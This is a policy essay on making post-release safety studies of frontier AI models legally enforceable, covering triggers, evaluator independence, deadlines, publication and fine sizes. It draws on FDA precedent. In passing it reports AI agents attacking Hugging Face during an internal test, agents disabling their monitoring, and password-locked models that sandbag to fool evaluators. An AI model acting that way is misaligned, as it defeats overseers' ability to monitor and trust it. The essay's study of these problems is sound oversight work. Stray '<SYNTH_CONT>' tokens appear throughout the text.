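The heart study for the arthritis pill would take about four years from its plan to its final report. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period, and few people might still care about the original by the end.

Many tests of AI models are much faster than drug studies because nobody has to wait for patients to fall ill. The results can also apply to later models. If a piece of software makes one model better at dangerous biology tasks, it will probably do the same for the next. It therefore makes sense to place the duty on the developer and apply the same question to each new model. The July FRONTIER bill does something similar by having the outside assessor examine how a developer manages risk across its models.

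When a study no longer serves a purpose, the FDA can release the company from it, but the company cannot drop the study on its own. An AI law would need the same rule, or a developer could escape any study by giving its next version a new name.

Harms that take years to appear are a harder problem. Suppose officials wanted to know whether doctors who rely on an AI model for three years become worse at diagnosis without it. The doctors would use several models in that time, so the study could show whether relying on such models does harm, but not which model caused it. A company could reasonably object to paying for a study mostly about its competitors' products.

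### Open weights that nobody can recall

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to collect it. According to *Certified Safe*, they recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died. Nobody can count the copies of an AI model whose weights are public the way inspectors could count the gallons of this drug.

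A bad result would therefore come too late for the usual remedy. It could still serve as a warning to those who have to defend against misuse of the model, such as companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and it could lead the developer not to publish the weights of its next model. Open weights also make one part of enforcement easier, because a university can download the model and run the missing biology tests without needing the developer's permission or free access under the Code.

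The best reply is to do more of the work before release. The July FRONTIER bill counts releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish a report on its assessments no later than the release. Kierans and colleagues would also hold developers responsible for what others do with their models, as nuclear operators with inadequate security are liable for harm that a third party causes. Such liability would give a developer a reason to test the model before publishing the weights.

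### Products that change after release

Developers keep updating their models, so a test can go out of date soon after it ends, unlike a drug trial. But other industries regulate products that change. Kierans and colleagues cite the aviation standard DO-178C, which requires documentation throughout the life of aircraft software so that auditors can trace how it developed. In cybersecurity, a developer's duties include monitoring its product and repairing flaws that others discover. Kierans and colleagues also cite work by Rismani and colleagues, who found that safety methods from aviation and medical devices uncovered hazards in machine learning but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Because a single FDA-style study is not enough for a changing model, developers would have to repeat shorter tests and record exactly which version they tested.

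In the re-test case, however, the developer changed nothing, and other people built the software. The July FRONTIER bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature, so other people's software might not count. The bill also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so the developer could argue that the danger came from the software.

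Testers could help settle that argument by re-running the same software with an older, weaker model. If the scores fell sharply, the newer model was contributing a lot. If they barely changed, that would support the developer's position, and officials should look at the software instead. Drug regulators face a similar problem when two medicines are harmful only in combination, and the FDA can require a study without knowing which one is responsible.

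### Danger before any release

A drug that a company never sells is unlikely to hurt the public, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal OpenAI test. A duty that began at release would not have covered them. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis by Stix and colleagues suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research. These systems could have wider permissions than the public versions without regulators knowing about them.

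This is a strong objection to relying on post-release studies alone, but it does not show that they are useless for models in public use. The biology tests in the example would be just as informative even if other models posed greater dangers inside the company. *Certified Safe* concludes that regulation should run from early development until after release. It also lists unapproved use, including internal use, among the five main obstacles to an approval system. Such a system might add to the danger, because a company that needed permission to sell a model but not to use it internally would have a reason to keep its best model to itself.

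The July FRONTIER bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a duty to test a model within 90 days of deployment would never begin for a model that only the company's own staff used. For the largest developers, the bill avoids this problem by applying the outside assessor's work to internal use as well, so the Under Secretary could order an ad hoc assessment of an unreleased model. Without such a rule, a pause in releases like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026 would postpone every duty that begins at release, even if the company kept using the new models itself.

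## Arguments for and against making the duties binding

Few advocates of binding AI rules have asked specifically for studies of released models. Most want tests before release, outside audits or limits on the pace of development. Much of the case for requiring post-release studies therefore comes from broader arguments about whether companies can regulate themselves, and some of these apply less well than others to a model already in use.

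### Competition and the careful company

Repeating a test takes money, computing power and specialists' time, but a bad result can be a much greater burden. A developer that finds a new danger in its model has to add safeguards that may annoy customers, restrict the model, or explain why it did neither. A rival that ran no test has no finding to respond to. While testing is voluntary, the company that looks hardest for problems bears most of the burden. A legal duty would spread that burden across all developers.

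Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a version of this view. He wrote in November 2026 that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if all the others behaved safely, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Karpf does not want Amodei to set the pace of that race, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning it.

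Competition can also reward caution. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can easily find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it repeated its biology tests in July. Amodei does not think such pressure is enough, since he wants a law.

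Opponents of AI rules often warn that such rules would help China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave this warning in September when he opposed a moratorium and said that companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. The objection is serious against pauses and government approval before release, but much weaker against post-release studies, because the model stays on sale while the developer tests it.

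### Who holds the evidence

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of frontier models depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after deployment. Much of the evidence will then be in usage records that the developer controls. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations made a related complaint in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments.

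However, developers do not see all the results of their models' use. If a doctor asks a model for a diagnosis, the developer may have the question and the answer, but the hospital learns whether the answer was right. If the model's weights are public, the developer may have neither the question nor the answer. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to manage risk alone. Gailmard and colleagues propose collecting incident reports from both developers and the businesses that use their models.

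But a hospital cannot test a version of the model without safeguards, or find out how many other hospitals have had the same problem. Only the developer can do either, unless it gives someone else access. This argument supports a duty to share data and access at least as strongly as a duty to run a study, because an outsider with both could run the study instead.

### Promises that become costly

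A company can easily keep a promise to test a model while the tests are cheap and the results are good. The promise matters more when a test might delay a product or force the company to restrict it, but the company then has the most reason to withdraw the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because it did not want to stop while its rivals continued. The signatories of the September letter wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

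The best argument for voluntary promises is that companies can correct them quickly, whereas a bad law may last for decades. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The FDA's record also gives some support to voluntary promises. Drug companies are about as punctual with promised studies as with similar required ones, although they cannot change those promises on their own.

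Governments can also pressure companies to keep a promise without passing a law. The Trump administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Companies may well follow it to stay on good terms with the government, but outsiders cannot check compliance with an unpublished framework, and officials can stop applying the pressure at any time.

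### Methods that are still immature

No measure of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon is as clear as a count of heart attacks in a drug trial. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, companies might have to keep running them long after every new model could pass them or detect that it was being tested. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes a related objection to government testing before release. Its *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that the FDA's approach is a poor fit because AI models are not drugs.

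Even systems much simpler than frontier models are hard to monitor. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers only medical tools that make predictions, such as a patient's risk of disease. It leaves out language models on the grounds that monitoring is an unsolved problem even for these simpler tools.

These are good reasons not to write a particular test into a statute. But a law can set the question and the deadline and leave the method to the testers, much as American bank regulators have done with stress tests. Immature methods also weaken voluntary tests, yet few people conclude that companies should stop running them.

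Immature testing methods matter more when a law attaches automatic consequences to a result. If a model had to come off the market whenever it scored above 60% on a certain test, a flaw in the test could remove a safe model or leave a dangerous one on sale. A duty only to run the test and report the result would avoid that problem, though officials would still have to decide how to respond to a bad result.

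### Paperwork and reasons not to look

Companies can follow safety rules and still miss serious dangers. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry, where governance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while operators followed the formal procedures. An AI developer could similarly send officials a long report every six months, full of tests that its model was certain to pass.

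Outside auditors would not necessarily prevent this. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026). Under a plan that ARI (2026) published in August, the government would accredit auditors and eventually assign some of them itself, so a company could not rely entirely on the most lenient one it could find.

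The objection is strongest against rules that require companies to describe their procedures. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* distinguishes auditing whether a company kept its word from an independent "crash test" of the product. A required study is more like the crash test. A developer can still choose an easy test, so somebody has to review the plan before the study begins, as the FDA does.

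Legal exposure could also discourage companies from looking for problems. When California sued OpenAI in November, some of the state's evidence came from the company's own publications about agents that had disabled monitoring. Other developers may decide that it is safer to do or publish less of this research, in which case tougher enforcement could reduce what everyone knows about such problems.

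This is a real drawback, but it mainly affects research that companies can choose not to do. Once the law requires a test, skipping it is an offence, so a company can't protect itself by not looking for problems. A law could also penalise companies for missing studies without penalising them for honestly reporting bad results. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field which found that thorough safety records can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. AI developers may find that less reassuring, since courts have little experience with cases like theirs.

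### Privacy

To detect misuse, a developer has to examine what people write to its models, which can include details of their illnesses, legal troubles and family quarrels. A law that required more monitoring, or gave officials the raw records, would let more people see those conversations and increase the damage from a leak.

Planned tests are much less of a problem, because specialists who try to get past a model's refusals write their own requests and do not need anyone else's. Health care offers a possible model for monitoring. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes that software at each hospital read the patient records and share only anonymous summaries with the manufacturer and the FDA.

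An AI developer could tell a regulator how many conversations per million its filters had flagged for weapons work, without handing over the conversations themselves. The regulator could not tell from that figure whether the filters had flagged the right conversations. An auditor might have to read a sample of conversations inside the company, so some loss of privacy seems unavoidable if anyone is to check the developer's claims.

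### Too few regulators

If the duties are binding, somebody in government has to decide what a study must find out, judge the results and pursue companies that are late. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes American oversight of AI as relying almost entirely on holding companies accountable after harm, with under-resourced regulators and penalties that are tiny for rich companies. Even the European AI Office may have too few people to evaluate models.

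Governments also hire from the same small group of experts as the companies they oversee. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined the California office that receives reports under the state's AI law, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to set up a new expert agency. It argues that the government has for decades applied laws written for other industries to new technology, and that each such shortcut makes the next problem harder to solve. A new agency would probably take years to build, and it would also have to compete for staff.

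But the shortage of experts is mainly a reason to impose a few precise duties instead of many vague ones. Regulators need experts to judge whether a company's monitoring was "appropriate", but not to check whether a report is late. If developers had no duties, officials who suspected a danger would have to run the tests themselves, which would take even more experts.

### Fixed costs and small companies

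David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

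The arithmetic supports him if every company has the same duty. A testing programme that cost $10 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but 20% for one with $50 million. Coleman and Pencina similarly worry that expensive safety checks would add to the advantage of the richest hospitals.

Lawmakers can largely avoid this by exempting small companies. The July FRONTIER bill reserves its heaviest duties for companies with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that regulation might apply above a certain level of annual spending on research or computing, which would tie the duties to the developer's size rather than to a particular model. Sacks wrote in an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some ideas in Anthropic's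 draft could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". But more companies cross any fixed computing threshold as computing gets cheaper, and he objected that the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

A threshold high enough to exempt startups will leave some smaller models without any required study. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates also worry about these models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Requiring large developers to test what others can do by fine-tuning their models might help, though nobody could test every variant.

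### AI medical devices as a test case

Thousands of patients already receive care that depends on AI, and Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a medical device already on sale. But according to Coleman and Pencina, the agency has described this authority as limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency alone cannot oversee medical AI after its release.

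Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment. This suggests that most manufacturers do not commit to follow-up when it is not required. Coleman and Pencina expect the risk of lawsuits and a ruined reputation from a faulty device to draw manufacturers into a voluntary system, but manufacturers already faced those risks when the review found so few plans.

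The 9% figure does not measure how many manufacturers monitor their tools. Some may do so without a plan in their FDA documents, and others may have a plan that they never carry out. The figure also does not show what a monitoring requirement would achieve, because the review had no comparable group of tools whose makers were all required to monitor them. Frontier AI developers may also behave differently from these manufacturers, because there are few such developers and they attract far more public attention.

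The FDA later asked how it should check the performance of AI devices in real use, and more than 100 organisations and individuals replied, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said that quality rules already provide for surveillance and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances and argued that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need any.

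That last argument is weaker than it looks. Dolin and colleagues explain that a fixed model can get worse when hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients or change their procedures. Similarly, a frontier model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools, even if its weights stay the same.

Hospitals and surgeons wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association said that many hospitals, especially rural ones, may not have the staff to do it. Such shortages would make it harder for the industries using AI to share the work, as Howell hopes they can. Patients asked for more openness. One of them, the health-care AI strategist Dan Noyes, wrote that the work does not end with approval.

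Even a willing manufacturer would find some of this work difficult. Dolin and colleagues propose a statistical test, in which the manufacturer should issue an alert when the data show that a tool's performance has fallen since release by more than the largest acceptable drop. To measure performance after release, the manufacturer needs to know which of the tool's answers were right, and a confirmed diagnosis may arrive late or never.

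Detecting a drop in accuracy can also require many cases. Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the manufacturer would need about 540 confirmed diagnoses from before the change and 540 from after. If the problem affected only a group that made up 5% of patients, the manufacturer would need records of about 10,800 patients from each period to find 540 in that group.

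Coleman and Pencina would concentrate on devices that behave unpredictably and could seriously hurt someone. For some of these, the manufacturer would periodically rerun the tests from before the device's approval, less often if the results stayed stable. This would be cheap, and an AI developer could do something similar. But the old tests would detect only changes in the model, so the developer would have to add new tools and attacks to detect changes in the world around it.

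### Between a promise and a required study

Some people would require companies to disclose their practices but not tell them which studies to run. California, New York and Illinois have broadly taken this approach, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi gives the main argument for this approach, which is that companies have much of the expertise, so they should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Lawmakers would then have better evidence when writing stricter rules.

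The weakness of this approach is that a company can disclose only the results it has. The *Washington Examiner* article criticizes the state laws for leaving developers "grading their own homework". *Trust but Verify* also recommends that California go beyond its law by strengthening the state's means of evaluating models.

Others would rather hold developers liable after harm occurs. A developer that expected to pay for a disaster would have a reason to look for dangers, and it would probably know better than any official which tests were worth running. This could work well for moderate harms, but a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million. A testing programme that removed the risk for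 $200 million a year would be worthwhile for the public, but liability alone would not persuade the developer to pay for it.

Kierans and colleagues describe how the United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can get money quickly, but the cap does nothing to reduce the damage. Kierans and colleagues want liability to work alongside better documentation and certification. The prospects for liability in Europe worsened when the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

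A third group would require companies to follow a process but leave the choice of methods to them. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 that regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities, not narrowly on the properties of its models. Under ARI's firmer plan, the government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle and could order accredited auditors to examine a company "for cause". This power resembles the FDA's authority to require a safety study when it has a specific reason for concern. This approach seems to suit a fast-changing technology better than a fixed list of tests, but it would need officials or auditors who could recognise and reject an inadequate test.

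### Who wanted what in late 2026

The September letter asked the Senate for safety standards set and enforced by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws. Its signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, so support extended well beyond AI safety groups. The letter does not mention post-release studies.

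A day earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* had already called for institutions that could evaluate frontier AI and monitor how its capabilities evolve. Such institutions could study released models, but creating them would not in itself require OpenAI to do so.

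Amodei set out five principles for a law on 30 November. Stanton lists them:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a power to block dangerous models;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a limit on the use of AI to improve itself, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one;
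- control over how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Most of these duties would begin before a model was released. A law could follow all five principles without requiring anyone to retest a model a year after its release.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture implies that Anthropic wants rules heavy enough to burden its rivals. After the company's draft bill leaked, safety campaigners made nearly the opposite complaint, that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that would override some state laws. Both criticisms could be right, since a company might gain from rules that are expensive for small rivals and easy for itself. A precise duty that applied only to the largest developers would be harder to criticise on either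 ground.

The administration publicly maintained that companies should look after safety themselves. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump in September as wholly committed to AI and uninterested in warnings about its risks. Sacks said that month that the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans may now be willing to work with them. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Supporters would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto.

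## How to write a post-release study requirement that can be enforced

The developer that skipped its biology re-test had written its own duty, owed nobody a document on a set date, and could have deleted the promise on day 89. A statute can remove these three weaknesses if its drafters define each part of the duty so that an outsider can check it. One vague part can make the rest unenforceable. For example, a heavy fine is useless if nobody can tell when the duty began.

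### What starts the duty

A study can be due on a calendar date, after a listed event, or when an official orders it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly classifies evaluation duties as periodic, triggered or continuous, with a separate category for rules that specify no timing.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers repeat a lightweight version of their risk assessment about every three months, and again before any large update. A fixed schedule makes a breach easy to prove, but a technique published the day after one test could go unexamined until the next. A requirement triggered by an event is better targeted, but it depends on agreement that the event has happened. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that "large updates" needed a more precise definition. If the definition is too loose, a company could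 avoid repeating the assessment by arguing that each update was too small to count.

The EU's Code of Practice later adopted part of this approach by using trigger points, but each company picks its own. No European or American law now in force requires testing every three months. Anthropic promised evaluations on that schedule but later dropped it.

An official can order a study of a danger that nobody listed in advance, even when the developer has changed nothing, but only if the official hears of the danger and is willing to act. It works well to schedule cheap automated tests at fixed dates and have an official order a full study when something looks wrong.

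Drafters also need to decide whether the duty covers models that only the company's own staff use. A duty that begins at release may miss these models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this gap to product law, which is based on the assumption that risks come from outside use. Counting the deadline from the date of an order avoids disputes over when a model was released, but drafters must still specify whether an official can order a study of an unreleased model.

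### What the official must find

The FDA's rule for safety studies is a sensible compromise. It requires a reason to suspect a serious risk and a finding that existing sources cannot settle the matter. If an official could order a study without giving a reason, companies would have little protection against expensive, speculative studies. Requiring the official to prove first that the model was dangerous would delay the study until it was too late to be useful.

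For an AI model, the second finding should cover the developer's earlier tests. For instance, the official might write that the developer tested the model in May without the software that researchers described in July. The company could dispute this specific claim by showing that it had already run the test with equivalent software, in which case the official would have to withdraw the order.

The law should also list what evidence can support the suspicion. Published research, incidents involving a similar model and new tools should all count. Otherwise, a company could argue that only harm caused by its own model was relevant. If the standard for suspicion is too high, officials will go years without issuing an order even as researchers publish warnings, but if it is too low, they will issue orders that give every company the same stock reasons.

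### What the study must find out

An order to "assess biological risk" is so broad that a two-page memo might satisfy it. An order to run one named benchmark is too narrow, because developers can train their models to do well on that benchmark, and it may soon become too easy to be informative.

A better question specifies the capability, the conditions and the comparison, and leaves the method to the testers. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for approving AI models the way regulators approve aircraft, calls for periodic evaluations after release that use the most advanced techniques available for drawing out a model's abilities. A legal order needs to add a cutoff date to that standard, and the date of the order is a workable one. Without a cutoff, testers could never finish, because new software would keep appearing and they would have to use it.

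The comparison matters because a high score alone may not show that a model adds risk. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases risk compared with what people could already do without it. Testers could therefore run the same tasks with an older model, or ask volunteers to attempt them with only a search engine.

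Some questions cannot be answered by testing the model at all. Stein and Dunlop divide the information available after release into three kinds:

- model integration and usage, which shows which companies and industries use a model;
- application use, which shows what people do with it;
- impacts and incidents, which show what harm follows.

Different organisations hold each kind of information, from the cloud company that runs the model to the hospital that learns what happened to its patients. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* proposes that governments link the three kinds. For example, if wrong diagnoses rose in hospitals that used a certain app, officials could check which model the app ran on and look for the same error elsewhere.

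Lawmakers have done the most to require data on incidents, which developers must report under the AI Act and the state laws. The EU Code also requires signatories to describe in their Model Reports how people have used the model, but not to report use by industry. Ziosi and colleagues say current monitoring practice draws on the same three categories, so the scheme has influenced how specialists organise the work even where no law requires the data.

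### Who runs the study

Developers know their models best and can usually test them soonest, but they can also cheat. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. An AI company could similarly report false results or give testers a different model from the one it sells.

Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. *The Role of Governments* warns that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and cites research on drug companies' own post-marketing studies. One remedy is for the developer to pay the regulator, which then appoints and pays the evaluator. A useful starting point for choosing an evaluator is the Code's definition of independence, which excludes anyone who depends on the developer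 financially, operationally or through its management.

*Certified Safe* would have the regulator and the developer run the periodic evaluations together. This would give officials direct knowledge of the tests, but they might find it awkward to criticise work they had helped to design. It also suggests that, before a model's release, the regulator repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without telling the developer in advance which ones. The same check would work for studies after release, and large gaps between the two sets of results would suggest a problem.

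No law has adopted joint periodic evaluations. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting outside evaluators now. It suggests using several evaluation organisations where appropriate, which would also make one evaluator's dependence on its client less likely to shape the result.

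### Access to the model and the data

The law should give evaluators both the public version of the model and the version with the fewest safeguards, as the Code does. For some questions, evaluators may also need to train the model further or inspect its workings, because people could do the same if the weights leaked.

The company could still give evaluators the wrong model. *Certified Safe* describes "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. It suggests identity numbers for models, though it says these probably would not stop a determined cheat. Evaluators could also buy ordinary access anonymously and compare the answers with those from the version they were given. The company would have to explain any marked difference, though a difference would not prove fraud, because developers often adjust models after release.

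The law must also require the developer to keep the evidence. If the developer deletes the model or the conversation records before the study begins, nobody can answer the study's question. The Code requires signatories to keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after it goes on the market. An order for a study should also require the developer to preserve a working copy of the model.

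The order may also need to cover cloud companies and app makers to obtain data on application use and incidents. If the law covered only developers, officials would have to rely on these companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### Milestones, and how long a model stays in service

If only the final report has a deadline, a company can do nothing for months before anyone can accuse it of a breach. Earlier deadlines for access and the study plan let an official spot a problem within days, as long as each deadline requires someone to deliver something the official can see.

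The final date should fall while people still use the model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 about five months later, in November, according to its announcements. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These dates don't show how long older models stay on sale, and businesses that have built products on a model may keep using it long after its successor arrives. Still, a study that takes a year will usually describe a model that is no longer its developer's best.

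Suppose researchers publish a worrying result in July about a model with the same release dates as Fable 5, and an official orders a study on 9 August. With a 75-day deadline, the report would be due on 23 October, shortly before the new version is released, but with a 180-day deadline it would be due on 5 February 2027, more than two months after the release.

The Code's six-monthly updates face a similar difficulty, because a model that has a stronger successor after five months might never need one.

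Seventy-five days should be enough for evaluators to run existing biology tasks with new software, but it would probably be too short for an experiment measuring how much the model helped human volunteers. The official should be able to set later dates for such experiments. To keep long deadlines from becoming routine, the official should fix those dates in the order and give reasons for them.

### Publication

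Publishing everything would expose trade secrets and might teach attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. But if only officials see the results, nobody else can tell whether the officials acted on them. The law can set separate disclosure rules for a study's status and its findings. A public register should always show the study's question, its original deadlines and whether the developer met them, because none of this would help an attacker. The official could then publish the method and conclusion after removing dangerous details.

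The official, not the company, should decide what to remove from the public version. If readers cannot tell from that version whether the model passed or failed, the official has removed too much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends that developers publish their planned responses and later progress updates. This makes it harder for a company to accept a criticism without acting on it.

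*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes a national register of frontier models. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and each entry would include a summary of how the developer monitors the model after release. Much of the register might remain confidential, but officials could use it to identify the models and companies that an order should cover.

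*The Role of Governments* warns that requiring companies to publish how many dangerous requests they catch could encourage them to detect less misuse, because a company that searches harder will look worse. Officials should therefore also ask how many conversations the company checked and what method it used. If reported misuse then fell suddenly without any change in use or safeguards, officials would have a reason to look more closely.

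### Excuses for delay

The law should excuse some delays, such as one caused by a flood at a company's data centre, but an exception for any "reasonable" delay could cover almost anything. The three-part test that the FDA has proposed for excusing delays in drug studies would work here with little change.

An AI law should also name the excuses developers are most likely to offer. A shortage of computing power should not count if the company was training a new model at the time. The release of a successor should not count either, because the company can choose when to release it. A delay by an evaluator should count if the regulator chose the evaluator, unless the developer caused the delay by withholding access.

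A company should have to request an extension before the deadline and explain what it has already done. If most studies receive extensions, the deadlines are unrealistic or the official granting them is too generous.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a company saves an amount S by skipping a study. If the chance of being caught and fined is p and the fine is F, it should expect to pay p × F on average. A company that cares only about money will do the study only if the expected fine is larger than the saving:

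p × F > S, so F > S / p

If the study costs $20 million and the company has an even chance of being fined for not doing it, the fine must exceed $40 million. If the chance is one in ten, the fine must exceed $200 million.

Skipping the study can save a company much more than the cost of testing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the study would reveal a danger and the company would have to restrict its model, losing $300 million in sales. Skipping the study then saves another $30 million on average. The total saving, S, rises to $50 million, and if the odds of being fined are even, the fine must exceed $100 million.

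Raising the chance of punishment, p, is often easier than raising the fine. If a report has a fixed due date, the official will know at once when it is missing, and p depends mainly on whether the official is willing to act. At p = 0.9, a fine of just over $22 million would be enough to deter a company from skipping the $20 million study.

A fine also deters better if the company must still do the study after paying it. A company caught skipping the study then pays both F and S, so the condition becomes p × (F + S) > S. With a 50% chance of being caught, the fine needs to exceed only $20 million. This assumes that the company cannot avoid the study by delaying it until it becomes pointless.

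The table compares three kinds of fine, using the original case in which the fine must exceed $40 million.

| Kind of fine | When it exceeds $40 million | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $1 million or $15 million | Never | Companies and courts can predict it | Large companies treat it as a price |
| $1 million a day | After 40 days | It rewards companies for correcting the breach quickly | It may hardly hurt the richest companies, and a late start to the count makes it smaller |
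| Up to 3% of annual revenue | If revenue is above about $1.33 billion | It grows with the company | It can be too small for a company with little revenue, or so large that officials hesitate to use it |

If fines have a fixed cap below what a company saves by not complying, as the FDA's do in this example, they cannot deter a purely financial decision to break the rule, even if the company is certain to be caught.

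Daily fines can have a maximum or a minimum. The July FRONTIER bill allows up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), so a court could impose much less. Senate bill S. 2938, which congress.wiki reproduces, would instead fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in a federal evaluation programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says this would probably deter companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. That seems right for violations that last for months, but a developer that was ten days late would owe $10 million at the minimum rate, which might be worth paying to protect an important product launch.

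Fines based on revenue suit companies of very different sizes, and McKernon and colleagues recommend them for their proposed register. The July FRONTIER bill applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*. The smallest of these companies would average about $1.67 billion a year, so a European-style maximum fine of 3% would be about $50 million, which is just large enough for a company of that size.

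For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. That would deter it from skipping the $20 million study if the chance of paying the full amount was more than one in 30. But officials may be reluctant to impose such a large fine for one missed study, and if companies expect never to pay it, a smaller fine that officials impose regularly may deter them more.

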